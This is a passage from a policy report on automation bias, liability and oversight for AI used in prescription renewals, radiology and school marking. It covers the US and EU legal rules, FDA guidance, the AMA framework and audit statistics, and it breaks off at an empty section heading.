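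*The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* reports on radiology residents who looked at mammograms again after seeing an AI's output. When they changed their confidence but not their reading, the main reason was that they trusted the AI more than their first judgement, so they became surer without necessarily seeing anything new.

Automation can also remove the cases people learn from. Trainee radiologists learn how much normal chests vary by reading thousands of normal X-rays, which software would clear first. New teachers learn which mistakes are common by marking many mediocre essays. If these tasks disappear, hospitals and schools may have to pay for practice that staff used to get by doing their jobs.

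Pedersen and colleagues recommend giving colonoscopy software to trainees first, because trainees gain the most from it. But in the studies of mammograms and aneurysms, the least experienced readers were the most likely to follow the machine when it was wrong. A training hospital that follows Pedersen and colleagues' recommendation should also have its trainees do some examinations without the software.

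### Comparing the remedies

Reviewers can record their own answer before they see the machine's. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that clinicians who saw an AI's suggestion before forming a judgement became noticeably more likely to defer to it. But physicians in the study by Chanda and colleagues answered first and still gave up 15 of 23 right answers when a citation seemed to support the model's mistake. According to *AI Consilium*, Everett and colleagues (2026) found that physicians did better with AI than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave the first opinion or the second.

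Judging first therefore probably helps, but it doesn't solve the problem. It also requires the reviewer to do the whole task, which uses up most of the time the machine was supposed to save. It is suitable for a cancer diagnosis but impractical for thousands of routine renewals.

**Warnings about doubtful answers.** *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomised trial in which 72 physicians trained in AI could consult ChatGPT-5.1 on six cases. Errors were inserted into three of the cases. One group also saw the model's usual accuracy and a traffic light for each case, based on ratings from three other language models. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the group without these warnings.

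This is the most direct evidence for any of the remedies, although the confidence interval runs from 1.4 to 13.9 points and the trial can't separate the effect of the traffic light from that of the accuracy figure. The warning also fails when the other models share the first one's mistake. The physician then sees a green light next to a wrong answer, which could be worse than seeing no light.

A hospital can plant known errors in the review queue and count how many its reviewers catch. Both trials with deliberate errors show that this works with written cases. In live care, someone would have to withdraw each planted error before it reached a patient.

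Planting errors is mainly useful for measuring how often reviewers catch mistakes. As Sánchez notes, reviewers who almost never override the software may be careless, or the software may simply be right, and the override rate alone doesn't show which. If reviewers catch 20 of 100 planted errors, their true catch rate is probably between 13% and 29%, at least for mistakes like those. Planting errors may also keep reviewers alert, which a hospital could test by planting them for only some of its staff.

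Sánchez proposes regularly checking how well staff perform without AI, but calls this a research question rather than a ready standard. To have an 80% chance of noticing a fall in one endoscopist's adenoma detection rate from 28.4% to 22.4%, a hospital would need about 820 unaided examinations before the fall and 820 after. The Polish doctors averaged 42 before and 34 after. A hospital can therefore use these checks to monitor a large department, but not an individual doctor.

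Practice without AI may not prevent the loss of skill either. Almost half of the Polish examinations after the software was introduced were done without it, and detection in those examinations still fell. If deskilling caused that fall, an occasional day without AI is unlikely to prevent it.

**Limits on caseload.** A cap on cases per hour would prevent reviews as fast as Cigna's. It would give reviewers time to check each case, but those who trust the software completely could still approve its mistakes. The organisation would also have to pay for more reviewing time or review fewer cases.

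Fully automating cases where human review adds nothing can free up time for better review elsewhere. In some experiments, people did worse with a model's help than the model did alone. In a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues, physicians with access to GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. But the trial used written cases, for which someone had already gathered and summarised the facts, so it is poor evidence for removing the doctor who examines the patient.

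Prescription renewals may be a better candidate. Suppose a physician has 1,000 minutes to review 1,000 recommended renewals, 20 of which are wrong, and that at one minute each she catches 20% of the errors and misses 16. If the software instead sends the 800 safest renewals straight to the pharmacy, she has five minutes for each of the other 200. If those 200 include 18 of the errors and the extra time raises her catch rate to 60%, she misses about seven. The other two errors go through unreviewed, so about nine remain instead of 16.

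The improvement depends on the software correctly identifying risky renewals. If the errors were spread evenly, 16 would be among the 800 renewals that nobody reviewed, and the total would rise to about 18. The clinic can test this beforehand by having physicians judge a random sample of the "safe" renewals without seeing the software's recommendations.

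## Who answers when an automated decision does harm

When a reviewer misses a machine's error and a patient is injured, a court may have to decide who must compensate the patient. The court asks what the patient can prove, and against whom. These questions are narrower than philosophers' worry about a responsibility gap, in which nobody deserves the blame.

### One injury and five possible defendants

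Suppose a Utah hospital runs renewal software under a state waiver like Doctronic's, and the woman who takes lisinopril asks it to renew her prescription for another 90 days. She mentions the spironolactone, but the software does not escalate her case and sends the order to the pharmacy. The prescriber named on the order is a physician employed by the hospital. Two days later he reviews the case for less than a minute and lets the order stand. Five weeks later, a high potassium level stops her heart. Paramedics restart it, but she has permanent brain damage.

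Alan Smith, who chairs Utah's medical licensing board, has asked who would be liable for a harmful refill, as Reason's *Utah's AI Prescription Experiment Faces Resistance From the Medical Establishment* (2026) recounts. The answer is uncertain. JD Supra's *Testing the Boundaries of Artificial Intelligence in Care Delivery* describes the law on AI and malpractice as not yet fully settled. Ordinary US rules suggest the following starting points:

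| Defendant | What she must prove | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Physician | He took less care than a reasonable physician would, and this caused her injury | Other physicians also renew without a recent blood test |
| Hospital | An employee was negligent, or the hospital chose, set up or monitored the software carelessly | The hospital holds most of the evidence |
| Developer | The software was defective, or the company designed or tested it carelessly | Courts disagree about whether software is a product |
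| Malpractice insurer | Usually that someone it covers is liable | The policy may not cover AI errors |
| State | It was careless, and its legal immunity does not apply | States are immune from many such claims |

### Negligence by the physician

To prove negligence, the woman has to show that the physician owed her a duty of care, that he breached it by failing to take reasonable care, and that this caused her actual harm. He almost certainly owed her a duty, because his name was on the prescription. Utah's waiver protects such a physician only from professional discipline, so it would not stop her from suing him.

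To show that he broke the duty, she would normally need another physician to testify that a careful doctor would have checked her potassium. The defence could reply that clinics often renew prescriptions with little review of recent tests, as Utah's policy office has acknowledged. Following common practice is not a complete defence, but juries give it a lot of weight.

She also has to prove that his mistake more likely than not caused the injury. If a phone call after two days would have prevented the injury in 60 out of 100 patients like her, she could recover her full losses. If it would have prevented only 40, she would recover nothing in many states, although some would compensate her for the lost chance.

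### The hospital's own liability

An employer is liable for its employees' negligence at work, even if the employer itself did nothing wrong. This helps an injured patient if she can prove that the physician was negligent. But software is not an employee, so if the physician did as well as anyone could in under a minute, there may be no employee negligence for which the hospital is liable.

She would then have to prove that the hospital itself was careless. It might have given him far too many cases, ignored earlier near-misses, or changed the confidence threshold to reduce escalations. Her lawyers would need the hospital's records to show this. The plaintiffs in the nH Predict case needed a court order to get similar documents.

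A hospital that tests its reviewers with planted errors could create evidence against itself. If it learned that its physicians caught only 20% of the errors and then did nothing, a jury would probably hold that against it. A hospital that never ran the test would have no such result, so hospitals have a reason not to test. Courts can remove that incentive by treating the failure to test as negligence too.

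### The developer and its contract

The woman could sue the developer for designing or testing the software carelessly. She could also sue under product liability, where the maker of a defective product may have to pay even if it took reasonable care. In many US states she would have to show that a safer design was feasible, which is easy here because the software could escalate anyone who takes both drugs and has no recent potassium result. She would find it harder to persuade the court that software counts as a product.

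Drug and device makers can often defend themselves by showing that they warned the physician, who was supposed to protect the patient. This defence is weaker if the software sends an order before any physician sees it. Doctronic's executives consider their AI part of the practice of medicine, according to KSL's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* A court that agreed might judge the software by what a careful physician would do, and might apply the limits that many states set on malpractice damages.

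The developer's contract with the hospital affects who ends up paying. These contracts often cap the developer's liability and require clinicians to check the output. Suppose the hospital settles for $2 million, and its contract lets it recover no more than $100,000 from the developer. The hospital and its insurer would pay at least $1.9 million, even if the developer was mostly at fault. The cap would not normally stop the woman from suing the developer directly, because she never signed the contract.

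### Doctronic's malpractice cover and the state's waiver

Doctronic has malpractice insurance that holds its AI to the same standard as a physician, according to Becker's Hospital Review. This should make it harder for the insurer to refuse a claim just because software made the mistake. But the patient would still have to prove Doctronic was liable, and the policy's limits and exclusions would determine how much the insurer paid.

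The company's agreement with Utah requires it to have enough financial resources to run the service responsibly, but sets no minimum level of insurance. Hospitals that buy similar software can't assume their existing policies will cover it. ProAssurance, a malpractice insurer, warns that traditional policies may not deal adequately with errors that AI contributed to.

A claim against the state would probably fail, because US states are immune from many lawsuits over policy and licensing decisions. Doctronic also agreed to cover any losses that the policy office and licensing division suffer because of the waiver. Utah's law allows such agreements to include restitution for users, according to National Law Review, but Doctronic's has no such term, so patients have only the ordinary legal remedies against the company.

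### The EU's revised Product Liability Directive

The woman would have a clearer claim against the developer under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must put into national law by December 9, 2026. According to Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026), the directive treats software as a product, including software run as an online service, and the provider of an AI system as a manufacturer. She would have to prove a defect, an injury and a causal link between them. She would not have to prove that anyone was careless, as Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026) explains.

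A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. A developer may therefore be liable even if its product has a good average record. Software that has safely renewed 10,000 prescriptions could still be defective if it overlooks an interaction listed in standard drug references. It would be much harder to call the software defective for missing a reaction that nobody had seen before. Most states will also exempt a manufacturer from liability if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time.

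The directive makes evidence easier to get. Once a claimant shows that her case is plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant documents. If the company does not comply, the court can presume that the product was defective. It can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes either excessively difficult to prove, although the company may rebut the presumption.

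Manufacturers can also no longer avoid liability by arguing that a defect arose after the sale if it came from an update they controlled or from their failure to supply a necessary safety update. They can't use a contract to exclude their liability to the injured person either.

The directive doesn't cover claims that the hospital or physician was careless. It also covers only certain kinds of harm, mainly death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, property damage and loss of personal data. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) notes that it does not cover lost money. A student who loses a university place because an engine misscored her essay would therefore have no claim under it, unless the error also harmed her health.

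### How far EU states have got

Most member states were slow to put the directive into national law. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reported that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished by late summer. Twelve others had draft laws, seven had taken initial steps, and five, including Spain and Greece, had made no known public progress.

Some EU member states were still far behind in December. *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026) reports that five days before the deadline, Austria had consulted on a draft, but its government had not sent a bill to parliament. Ireland had not published a draft, according to Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), although the responsible department had said it would meet the deadline.

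Delay matters because a directive generally binds governments, not private companies. Until a state changes its law, an injured patient would normally have to sue the developer under the old rules, which did not clearly cover software. She might also be able to sue the state for the delay. Even in states that meet the deadline, the new rules cover only products that reach the market from December 9. Both sets of rules will therefore apply for about ten years, according to Legal 500's *Cross-border Class Actions, Collective Redress, And The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026).

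Patients' chances of winning a claim will also differ between countries. Finland will not let manufacturers argue in their defence that nobody could have discovered the defect, while Germany will still allow this for most products. Finland and Sweden have also proposed wording that could make the presumptions easier to trigger, and Reed Smith suggests that courts may have to decide whether the directive allows this.

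Italy has added separate rules for harm caused by AI systems. According to Mondaq's *Italy's Evolving AI Framework*, a decree in force since September 30, 2026, provides for disclosure of evidence, creates a rebuttable presumption of causation, and lets injured people sue the liability insurer directly.

The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive to make negligence claims easier, but later withdrew it. The Italian MEP Brando Benifei discussed the gaps this has left in an interview with Jahangir (2026), *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that lawmakers are split over bringing such rules back. In the UK, the Law Commission has proposed treating software as a product, but its consultation runs until January 2027.

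### The moral crumple zone

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that when an automated system fails, the person working most closely with it can take the blame despite having had little control over it. The title refers to the front of a car, which crumples in a crash to protect the driver, but here the person who takes the blame protects the system's reputation.

Elish's examples include the operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the pilots of an Air France jet that crashed. The blog Memex applies the idea to the safety driver in an Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in 2018. The driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment, while prosecutors did not charge Uber.

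The physician named on an automated renewal could end up in the same position. Adam Oskowitz, Doctronic's co-founder, imagines doctors managing thousands more patients than they do today. A doctor with that many patients would have very little control over any one renewal, but a patient's lawyer would still see the doctor's name first.

People who work alongside a machine can still be responsible for its errors. The Cigna doctors who reportedly signed denials in bulk must have known that they had not read the files. Responsibility should depend on whether the person had a real chance to catch the error. If the employer took that chance away, for instance by allowing too little time, most of the responsibility should move to the employer. But a doctor who knows that he can't review the cases properly still has some duty to say so.

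### What mock jurors think of radiologists who overrule AI

In a 2025 study, Michael Bernstein and colleagues tested whether potential jurors blame doctors in this way. They gave 1,334 US adults a case in which a radiologist had missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer. They randomly varied whether the radiologist had used AI and whether the AI had found the abnormality (Brown University, *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds*, 2025).

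According to AZmed, which sells X-ray software, 72.9% of study participants held a radiologist liable for missing something the AI had flagged. Penn State reports that participants were less likely to hold the radiologist liable when the AI had missed it too, even though the radiologist's mistake was the same.

AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* reports that telling participants the AI's error rates weakened the effect. This makes sense because software can flag many scans on which radiologists find nothing, as it did in the NHS silent trial of chest X-rays. A juror who hears about a single case, chosen because the software was right, can easily overestimate its reliability.

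A second study, published in March 2026, tested whether the way a radiologist uses AI affects how jurors decide a malpractice case. Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI* reports that nearly 300 mock jurors heard about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed that the AI had flagged. In one version he read the scan once, after the AI had flagged it, and in the other he read it both before and after seeing the AI's result. Jurors sided with the patient less often when the radiologist had read the scan twice, according to AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026).

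Bernstein told AJMC that reading scans twice takes hospitals longer but should reduce their liability. The extra time is worthwhile if it also catches more bleeds. In the study, however, the radiologist missed the bleed whether he read the scan once or twice, and the second reading only made him look more careful.

These participants judged short hypothetical cases, so the effect could be smaller in a real trial, where each side calls experts. But lawyers settle cases based on what they expect a jury to do. If radiologists believe that overruling AI is legally risky, some may accept findings they think are wrong. Patients would then have more unnecessary tests, and the hospital would lose much of the benefit of human review.

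### What doctors and developers want

In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI and asked for comments by October 19. National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) stresses that the paper doesn't set policy.

Groups representing healthcare providers asked the agency to make technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of generative AI medical devices, arguing that the makers are best equipped to evaluate them (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). The American Medical Association wants to limit physicians' liability for flaws they had no reason to know about, an aim shared by The Doctors Company, a malpractice insurer. The association also wants companies that enforce secrecy about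 a product's flaws to be liable for the resulting harm.

Business groups are more worried about excessive regulation. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports assessing a device by how independently it acts and how much harm a wrong output could do, but warns that badly calibrated rules could delay patients' access to useful tools and discourage investment.

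The providers' argument is strong when the fault is in the software, because a hospital can't inspect the training data or see how often the product fails elsewhere. It is weaker when the harm comes from a threshold the hospital chose or a workload it imposed.

The FDA can't decide who pays damages, which is mainly a matter of state law. Stricter federal approval could even protect developers from some lawsuits. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that the FDA's most demanding form of approval blocks many state-law claims against a device's maker. Most medical software goes through lighter review, which usually doesn't block such claims.

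### Judgments and settlements so far

Courts have given little guidance on who pays when medical AI injures a patient. The lawsuits over nH Predict and Cigna's PxDx are still open, and both concern refusals to pay for care. In 2024 the Texas attorney general settled with Pieces Technologies over the error rate it advertised for its software, which summarises hospital patients' records. The company agreed to disclose more about the software's accuracy, but the case did not involve an injured patient.

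The lack of court judgments is weak evidence that the software is safe. Malpractice cases take years, many end in confidential settlements, and a patient may never learn that software made the decision.

### The Houston teachers' case

Education has a clearer precedent, although it concerns teachers. Houston's school district rated them partly with a statistical system called EVAAS, which estimated each teacher's effect on students' test scores. The district used low ratings as grounds for ending teachers' contracts. A private company ran the system and kept its detailed workings secret.

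The teachers' union sued, and in May 2017 a federal judge let one of its claims go to trial. The US Constitution's guarantee of due process means that a public employer can't take away a protected job without a fair procedure. The judge reasoned that teachers could not check whether their scores were right, so they could not properly contest a dismissal based on them. The district had admitted that mistakes could happen but would not recalculate one teacher's score, because rerunning the system would cost money and could change other teachers' scores.

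The judge rejected the union's other main claims and did not decide whether any score was wrong. The case settled that October, before trial. The district agreed not to dismiss teachers based on scores they could not verify.

### Remedies for students

A misgraded student's best remedy is usually a new mark, as in the Texas rescoring system, and she will rarely get damages. US courts generally refuse to hear claims for "educational malpractice", partly because it is hard to show what would have happened with better schooling. The due process argument used in Houston is also harder for students to make, because a low mark alone usually doesn't take away anything that due process protects. School districts that challenged Texas's scoring engine also faced the education commissioner's immunity.

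If software wrongly flags a student for using AI, she has somewhat more protection when the punishment is serious. A US public school must tell her what the accusation is and hear her side before suspending her. At a private school, she would usually have to show that the school broke its own rules or its contract with her.

Judges tend to defer to schools that have gathered their own evidence. In *Harris v. Adams* (2024), a federal judge in Massachusetts refused to order a high school to undo a student's punishment for using AI on a history project. Besides using a detector, the teacher had checked the document's revision history, which showed that the student had spent about 52 minutes in it, while his classmates had spent seven to nine hours. A school with only a detector's score would have a much weaker case.

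Even a successful challenge may come too late, as it did for some university applicants in England in 2020. Students benefit more from a correction before places are allocated than from a right to sue a year later.

### Control, knowledge and the power to prevent harm

One principle is to divide responsibility according to each party's control over the decision, knowledge of the risk and power to prevent the harm. In the renewal case, the developer wrote the interaction rules and could see errors from every customer. The hospital set the physician's workload and could switch the software off. The physician could have phoned the patient but had less than a minute to realise that he should. On these facts, the developer and the hospital should bear most of the responsibility.

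Under this principle, the state also bears more responsibility than it does under the law. Utah's policy office knew what pharmacy records leave out when it decided not to require access to patients' full records. It may have had good reasons, but it had the power to prevent some injuries, while Doctronic agreed to cover its losses.

Under this principle, knowledge has to include what a defendant should have known, or a developer could benefit from not monitoring its product. Even then, the principle doesn't guarantee that the patient gets paid. Suppose a jury sets the woman's losses at $2 million and assigns 60% of the fault to the developer, 30% to the hospital and 10% to the physician. In Utah each defendant generally pays only its own share, so if the developer is bankrupt and uninsured, she gets $800,000. A state could reduce this risk by requiring enough insurance before it waives its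 rules.

### No-fault compensation

Under a no-fault scheme, an injured person gets compensation without proving that anyone was at fault. New Zealand covers many injuries from medical treatment this way, and in return patients mostly give up the right to sue for damages. The US has a narrower scheme for vaccine injuries, which it funds with a tax of 75 cents for each disease that a dose protects against.

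A similar fund for automated renewals could pay the woman without a long argument about the minute the physician spent on her renewal or whether software is a product. She would still have to show that the renewal caused her injury, which could be difficult if she also had kidney disease.

The cost would depend on how safe the software was. If one renewal in 10,000 caused a serious injury and the average payment was $200,000, the fund would need $20 per renewal, five times what Doctronic charges. At one injury in 200,000, it would need $1. By the rule of three, a company would need about 600,000 renewals without a serious injury to show that its rate was that low.

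A flat levy would give careless developers little reason to improve, because they would pay no more than safer competitors. The fund could instead charge each company according to its claims record, but it would need many claims to distinguish a dangerous product from one whose record was bad by chance.

A no-fault fund would also have to replace the investigations that lawsuits now force. The documents about nH Predict came from a lawsuit that the families would not have brought if they had received a payment. The fund should therefore investigate each serious injury and publish the results by product, so that other hospitals can find out whether their software has the same defect.

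## How oversight can be arranged

For the woman who takes lisinopril, compensation from a court or a no-fault fund would come only after her heart had stopped. Regulators, hospitals and schools can act earlier by refusing to allow a system, limiting what it does at first, checking its work, letting people challenge its decisions and switching it off. The law covers most of these steps, but a rule does little unless someone has the time and information to carry it out.

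### Permission under US device law

If software counts as a medical device in the US, the FDA can demand evidence that it is safe and effective before anyone sells it. Congress exempted some software that helps professionals make decisions in 2016. According to the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), exempt software must meet all four of these criteria:

- It does not analyse medical images, signals from laboratory instruments or patterns from sensors such as heart monitors.
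- It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's record or a treatment guideline.
- It supports a health professional's decision, for example by recommending options.
- It lets the professional check the basis for each recommendation, so that she does not rely mainly on the software.

One of the FDA's examples of exempt software warns a doctor about low potassium when she prescribes digoxin, a heart drug. Software that warns about high potassium when she prescribes lisinopril would probably be exempt too. The potassium result in the patient's record counts as medical information, but software that calculates the result from the laboratory instrument's raw signal fails the first criterion. So does software that sorts chest X-rays or adjusts insulin doses using data from a continuous glucose sensor.

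Renewal software that sends orders to the pharmacy by itself fails the third criterion, because it replaces the professional's judgement. The FDA also treats software that makes recommendations to patients as a device.

The fourth criterion depends on what the developer intends. The FDA recommends that developers describe the software's data, logic and test results in plain language, and that the software flag missing patient information. But a hospital could buy exempt software and give its physicians one minute per renewal, which is too little time to read any of this, so the criterion works only if the hospital also limits the caseload.

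### What the January 2026 guidance changed

The FDA issued new guidance on these criteria on January 6, 2026, and replaced it with another version on January 29. The law firm Covington said the first version made useful clarifications but left most of the agency's 2022 policy in place.

The clearest change concerns software that gives a single recommendation. Under the 2022 guidance, exempt software had to offer a list of options, even if only one made medical sense. The FDA now says it does not intend to enforce device rules against software that gives one recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate, if the software meets the other criteria. Such software could, for example, recommend a particular antibiotic based on the patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics. This is weaker than an exemption, because the FDA has not changed its reading of the law and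 could start enforcing the rules again. National Law Review points out that the agency has not explained how it will judge when only one option is appropriate.

The FDA also changed how it deals with urgent decisions. In 2022 it held that software for time-critical decisions failed the third criterion. It now applies the fourth, reasoning that a professional making an urgent decision is unlikely to have time to check the basis for a recommendation. The result is mostly the same. Software that predicts a patient's long-term risk of a heart attack can be exempt from device rules, but software that predicts the risk over the next 24 hours can't.

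The agency also considers how automated the software is, because it recognises the risk of automation bias, in which people follow wrong advice from software or fail to act because it did not prompt them. Both errors also occur in work that isn't urgent. For example, a physician with 200 prescription renewals to approve before lunch is short of time even if each patient could safely wait a week.

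### Where device law meets state licensing

The FDA regulates medical products, while states decide who may practise medicine. Software that renews prescriptions by itself is arguably both a product and a practitioner. Doctronic's executives regard their AI as part of the practice of medicine, which would leave its regulation mainly to the states. But software that takes a patient's history and decides on treatment also looks much like a medical device.

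According to Covington, the FDA's January guidance does not address AI-generated prescription renewals. Utah's waiver does not stop the FDA from acting against a product the state has allowed, and FDA clearance would not allow software to prescribe in a state that reserves prescribing for licensed people.

Federal law also lets pharmacies dispense prescription drugs only if a licensed practitioner has prescribed them. A bill introduced in Congress in January 2025, the Healthy Technology Act, would let AI count as such a practitioner if the state authorised it and the FDA had cleared or approved it. Requiring both permissions makes sense because the FDA can better test a product, while a state can better see how local clinics use it. Without this requirement, each regulator could assume that the other has checked the software.

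### Testing software as medicine tests doctors

The FDA's August 2026 discussion paper on generative AI outlines how the agency might decide what evidence to demand. The agency would rate each software function on two axes. The first is how independently the software acts. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) lists the four levels of this axis as giving information, directing someone to act, acting under a professional's supervision, and acting with full autonomy. The second axis is how serious the consequences would be if someone relied on a wrong output.

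Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) gives some of the FDA's examples of how risk varies by task. Suggesting hydrocortisone for a poison ivy rash is low-risk, while telling a patient how to adjust her insulin is high-risk, even though the software only gives advice. Autonomously prescribing antibiotics for a confirmed throat infection is less risky than autonomously ordering a clot-dissolving drug for a stroke. Adding "talk to your doctor" to a firm instruction would not lower its risk rating.

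Supervised software is little safer than autonomous software if the supervisor misses most of its errors. A developer that wants a lower risk rating because a clinician supervises its product should therefore have to show how many errors clinicians catch.

Like a doctor, software that accepts any question can't be tested on every possible one, so the FDA suggests starting with a test similar to a medical exam. Its ten test areas include recognising emergencies, knowing drug interactions, calculating doses, and giving consistent answers to reworded questions. For the lisinopril renewal, testers could mention spironolactone in twenty different ways and count how often the software escalates the case.

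The second stage would test the software in more realistic conditions. Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes methods ranging from running the software on old patient records or in a silent trial to a randomised trial. Developers would match the method to the level of risk.

Passing an exam is weaker evidence of competence for software than for a doctor. A doctor who passes a pharmacology exam has also spent years with patients, so examiners can assume many other abilities. Software can pass the same exam and still make a mistake that no doctor would make. The questions may also have been in its training data, which the FDA recognises as a problem with public tests.

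None of this is policy yet. The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* leaves open whether the agency would need new legal powers. According to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the FDA paper does not specify how much evidence each level of risk would require, and formal policy could be years away.

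Sources disagree about whether any device on the market uses generative AI in a regulated way. MedTech Dive reports that none does, but Innolitics points to UpDoc, which the FDA cleared in December 2025. UpDoc's language model talks to the patient, while fixed rules determine the treatment, so it is a weak precedent for devices in which the model makes the decision.

### High-risk systems under the EU's AI Act

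The EU's AI Act treats educational software as high-risk if it is used to decide admissions, evaluate what students have learned, assign them to a level of education or monitor exams for cheating. Medical software is high-risk if it is a medical device that needs an outside assessment, as most diagnostic software does. The Act also lists some other health uses as high-risk, such as emergency triage and pricing health insurance.

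Under the EU AI Act, developers of high-risk systems must manage known risks, use suitable data, document how the systems work, build them to keep logs, and test their accuracy. Hospitals and schools that use such a system must follow its instructions, monitor it and keep the logs. The Act has some exceptions for minor tasks, so a tool that only checks whether a teacher's past marks depart from her usual pattern may not count as high-risk.

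The EU has postponed these duties. The new date depends on the type of system:

| Type of system | Examples | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses that the Act lists | Marking, admissions, exam monitoring, emergency triage | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
| Products under existing safety laws | Medical devices that need an outside assessment | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |

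Most systems already on the market by the general deadline will not have to comply unless their developers change the design significantly, although systems used by public authorities have a separate deadline. A school or hospital that buys software before the general deadline can still write the same duties into its contract.

### Article 14 and the ban on emotion recognition

Article 14 of the Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret and override the system's output, and stop the system. A separate article requires hospitals and schools to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

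These duties cover much of what a reviewer needs, but the Act does not set a minimum time per case or require anyone to measure how many errors overseers catch. Awareness is also a weak safeguard, since faulty advice lowered the scores of physicians in the Pakistani trial even though they had taken a course on evaluating AI output. A hospital that wants Article 14 to work therefore has to test its overseers with known errors and adjust their workload based on the results.

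The Act bans some uses. Since February 2, 2025, schools and employers may not use AI to infer people's emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. Software that infers boredom from students' faces is therefore illegal in EU classrooms. The European Commission reads the ban as covering only biometric data, such as faces and voices. Software that scans students' writing for signs of distress would not be banned, although privacy law still applies.

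### Widening a system's authority in steps

A regulator's permission doesn't tell a clinic how much to let the software do on its first day. On October 13, 2026, the AMA published a framework for AI agents that carry out clinical work. Its central principle, as Kallur reports for National Law Review, is that "clinical authority should be earned through evidence and maintained through demonstrated performance". The framework has four parts, which a clinic could apply to renewal software like this:

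| Part | What the AMA wants defined | Example for renewals |
|---|---|---|
| Function | The task, the patients and the setting | Renew listed drugs for adults at an unchanged dose |
| Evidence and risk | Proof that the system can do the task, and what happens if it fails | Results for patients who take lisinopril with spironolactone |
| Authority and oversight | What the system may do, and under whose supervision | A physician approves every renewal until the error rate is known |
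| Accountability | Who answers for the risks and outcomes | A named medical director who can switch the software off |

The AMA wants clinics to keep reassessing the evidence and how much authority the system has, so that they can reduce its authority as well as expand it. Utah's staged review is similar, but the state's agreement with Doctronic set no thresholds for passing each stage. A clinic could set these thresholds before launch, along with the results that would return the software to an earlier stage.

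The framework is voluntary. Its rule for accountability closely matches the principle of control, knowledge and power to prevent harm, but can be hard to apply. Muoio (2026), in *Who's responsible when clinical AI goes wrong?*, reports that the AMA followed the framework on October 29 with a more detailed account of how different parties should share responsibility. A hospital and a developer can still disagree about who controlled a confidence threshold, so they should specify who controls it in their contract before the first patient uses the system.

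The nearest US equivalent in education, which is older and narrower, is the 2014 edition of the testing standards published jointly by three associations of researchers and psychologists. Under these standards, programmes that score complex answers by algorithm should document the basis for doing so. This covers function and evidence, but not when a state may let the algorithm score alone. Ofqual addressed authority more directly in 2024 by telling exam boards in England that using AI as the sole marker of students' work would not comply with its rules.

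### Performance drift

Software can become less accurate after launch, which is known as performance drift. A clinic's patients may change, for example when it starts to serve a nursing home. Doctors may start to prescribe a new drug that raises potassium and is missing from the software's list of interactions. Students may begin to write with AI, as they did after e-rater was trained on human-written essays. The software itself can also change, because many medical products rely on a language model from another company, which may update it without the hospital's knowledge.

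One check is to rerun a fixed set of test cases. Innolitics has proposed doing this every night, which would quickly reveal a change in the model. The test cases stay the same, so someone has to look at current cases to detect a change in the patients.

Indirect signs can give an early warning. Suppose renewal software normally escalates 14% of requests, and the share falls to 11% over the next 1,000. A fall that large would rarely happen by chance. The patients may have become healthier, or the software may have stopped receiving part of their records. A clinician would have to read some of the cases to find out.

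The FDA is considering whether to accept more uncertainty before release in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics, which advises device companies and would benefit from faster approvals, argues that a study before release tests one version on one group of patients, while monitoring can find failures that nobody predicted. That is true, but the patients treated in the meantime bear the extra risk. The trade is more reasonable for acne cream than for breast screening, where errors take much longer to discover. Lenz also notes that the FDA has offered a similar trade for other devices but has been reluctant to make it in practice.

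### What a random audit can find

The most direct way to monitor a system is to have qualified people check a random sample of its outputs. If a share *p* of outputs is wrong and an auditor checks *n* of them, the chance of finding at least one error is:

$$P = 1-(1-p)^n$$

If software gets 0.5% of renewals wrong, a clinic that checks 200 of them has a 37% chance of finding no errors, and a clinic that checks 600 has a 5% chance. At that rate, the software would make 5,000 errors in a million renewals.

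The formula assumes that the auditor recognises every error. If she recognises only 60% of them, she has a 45% chance of finding one in the audit of 200 outputs, and would need to check about 1,000 to have a 95% chance.

Finding one error also gives only a rough idea of how common errors are, since one error in 200 outputs is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.01% to 2.8%. To tell whether the software is getting worse, a clinic needs a much larger sample, which small clinics could collect by pooling their audits.

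### Cases the machine did not flag

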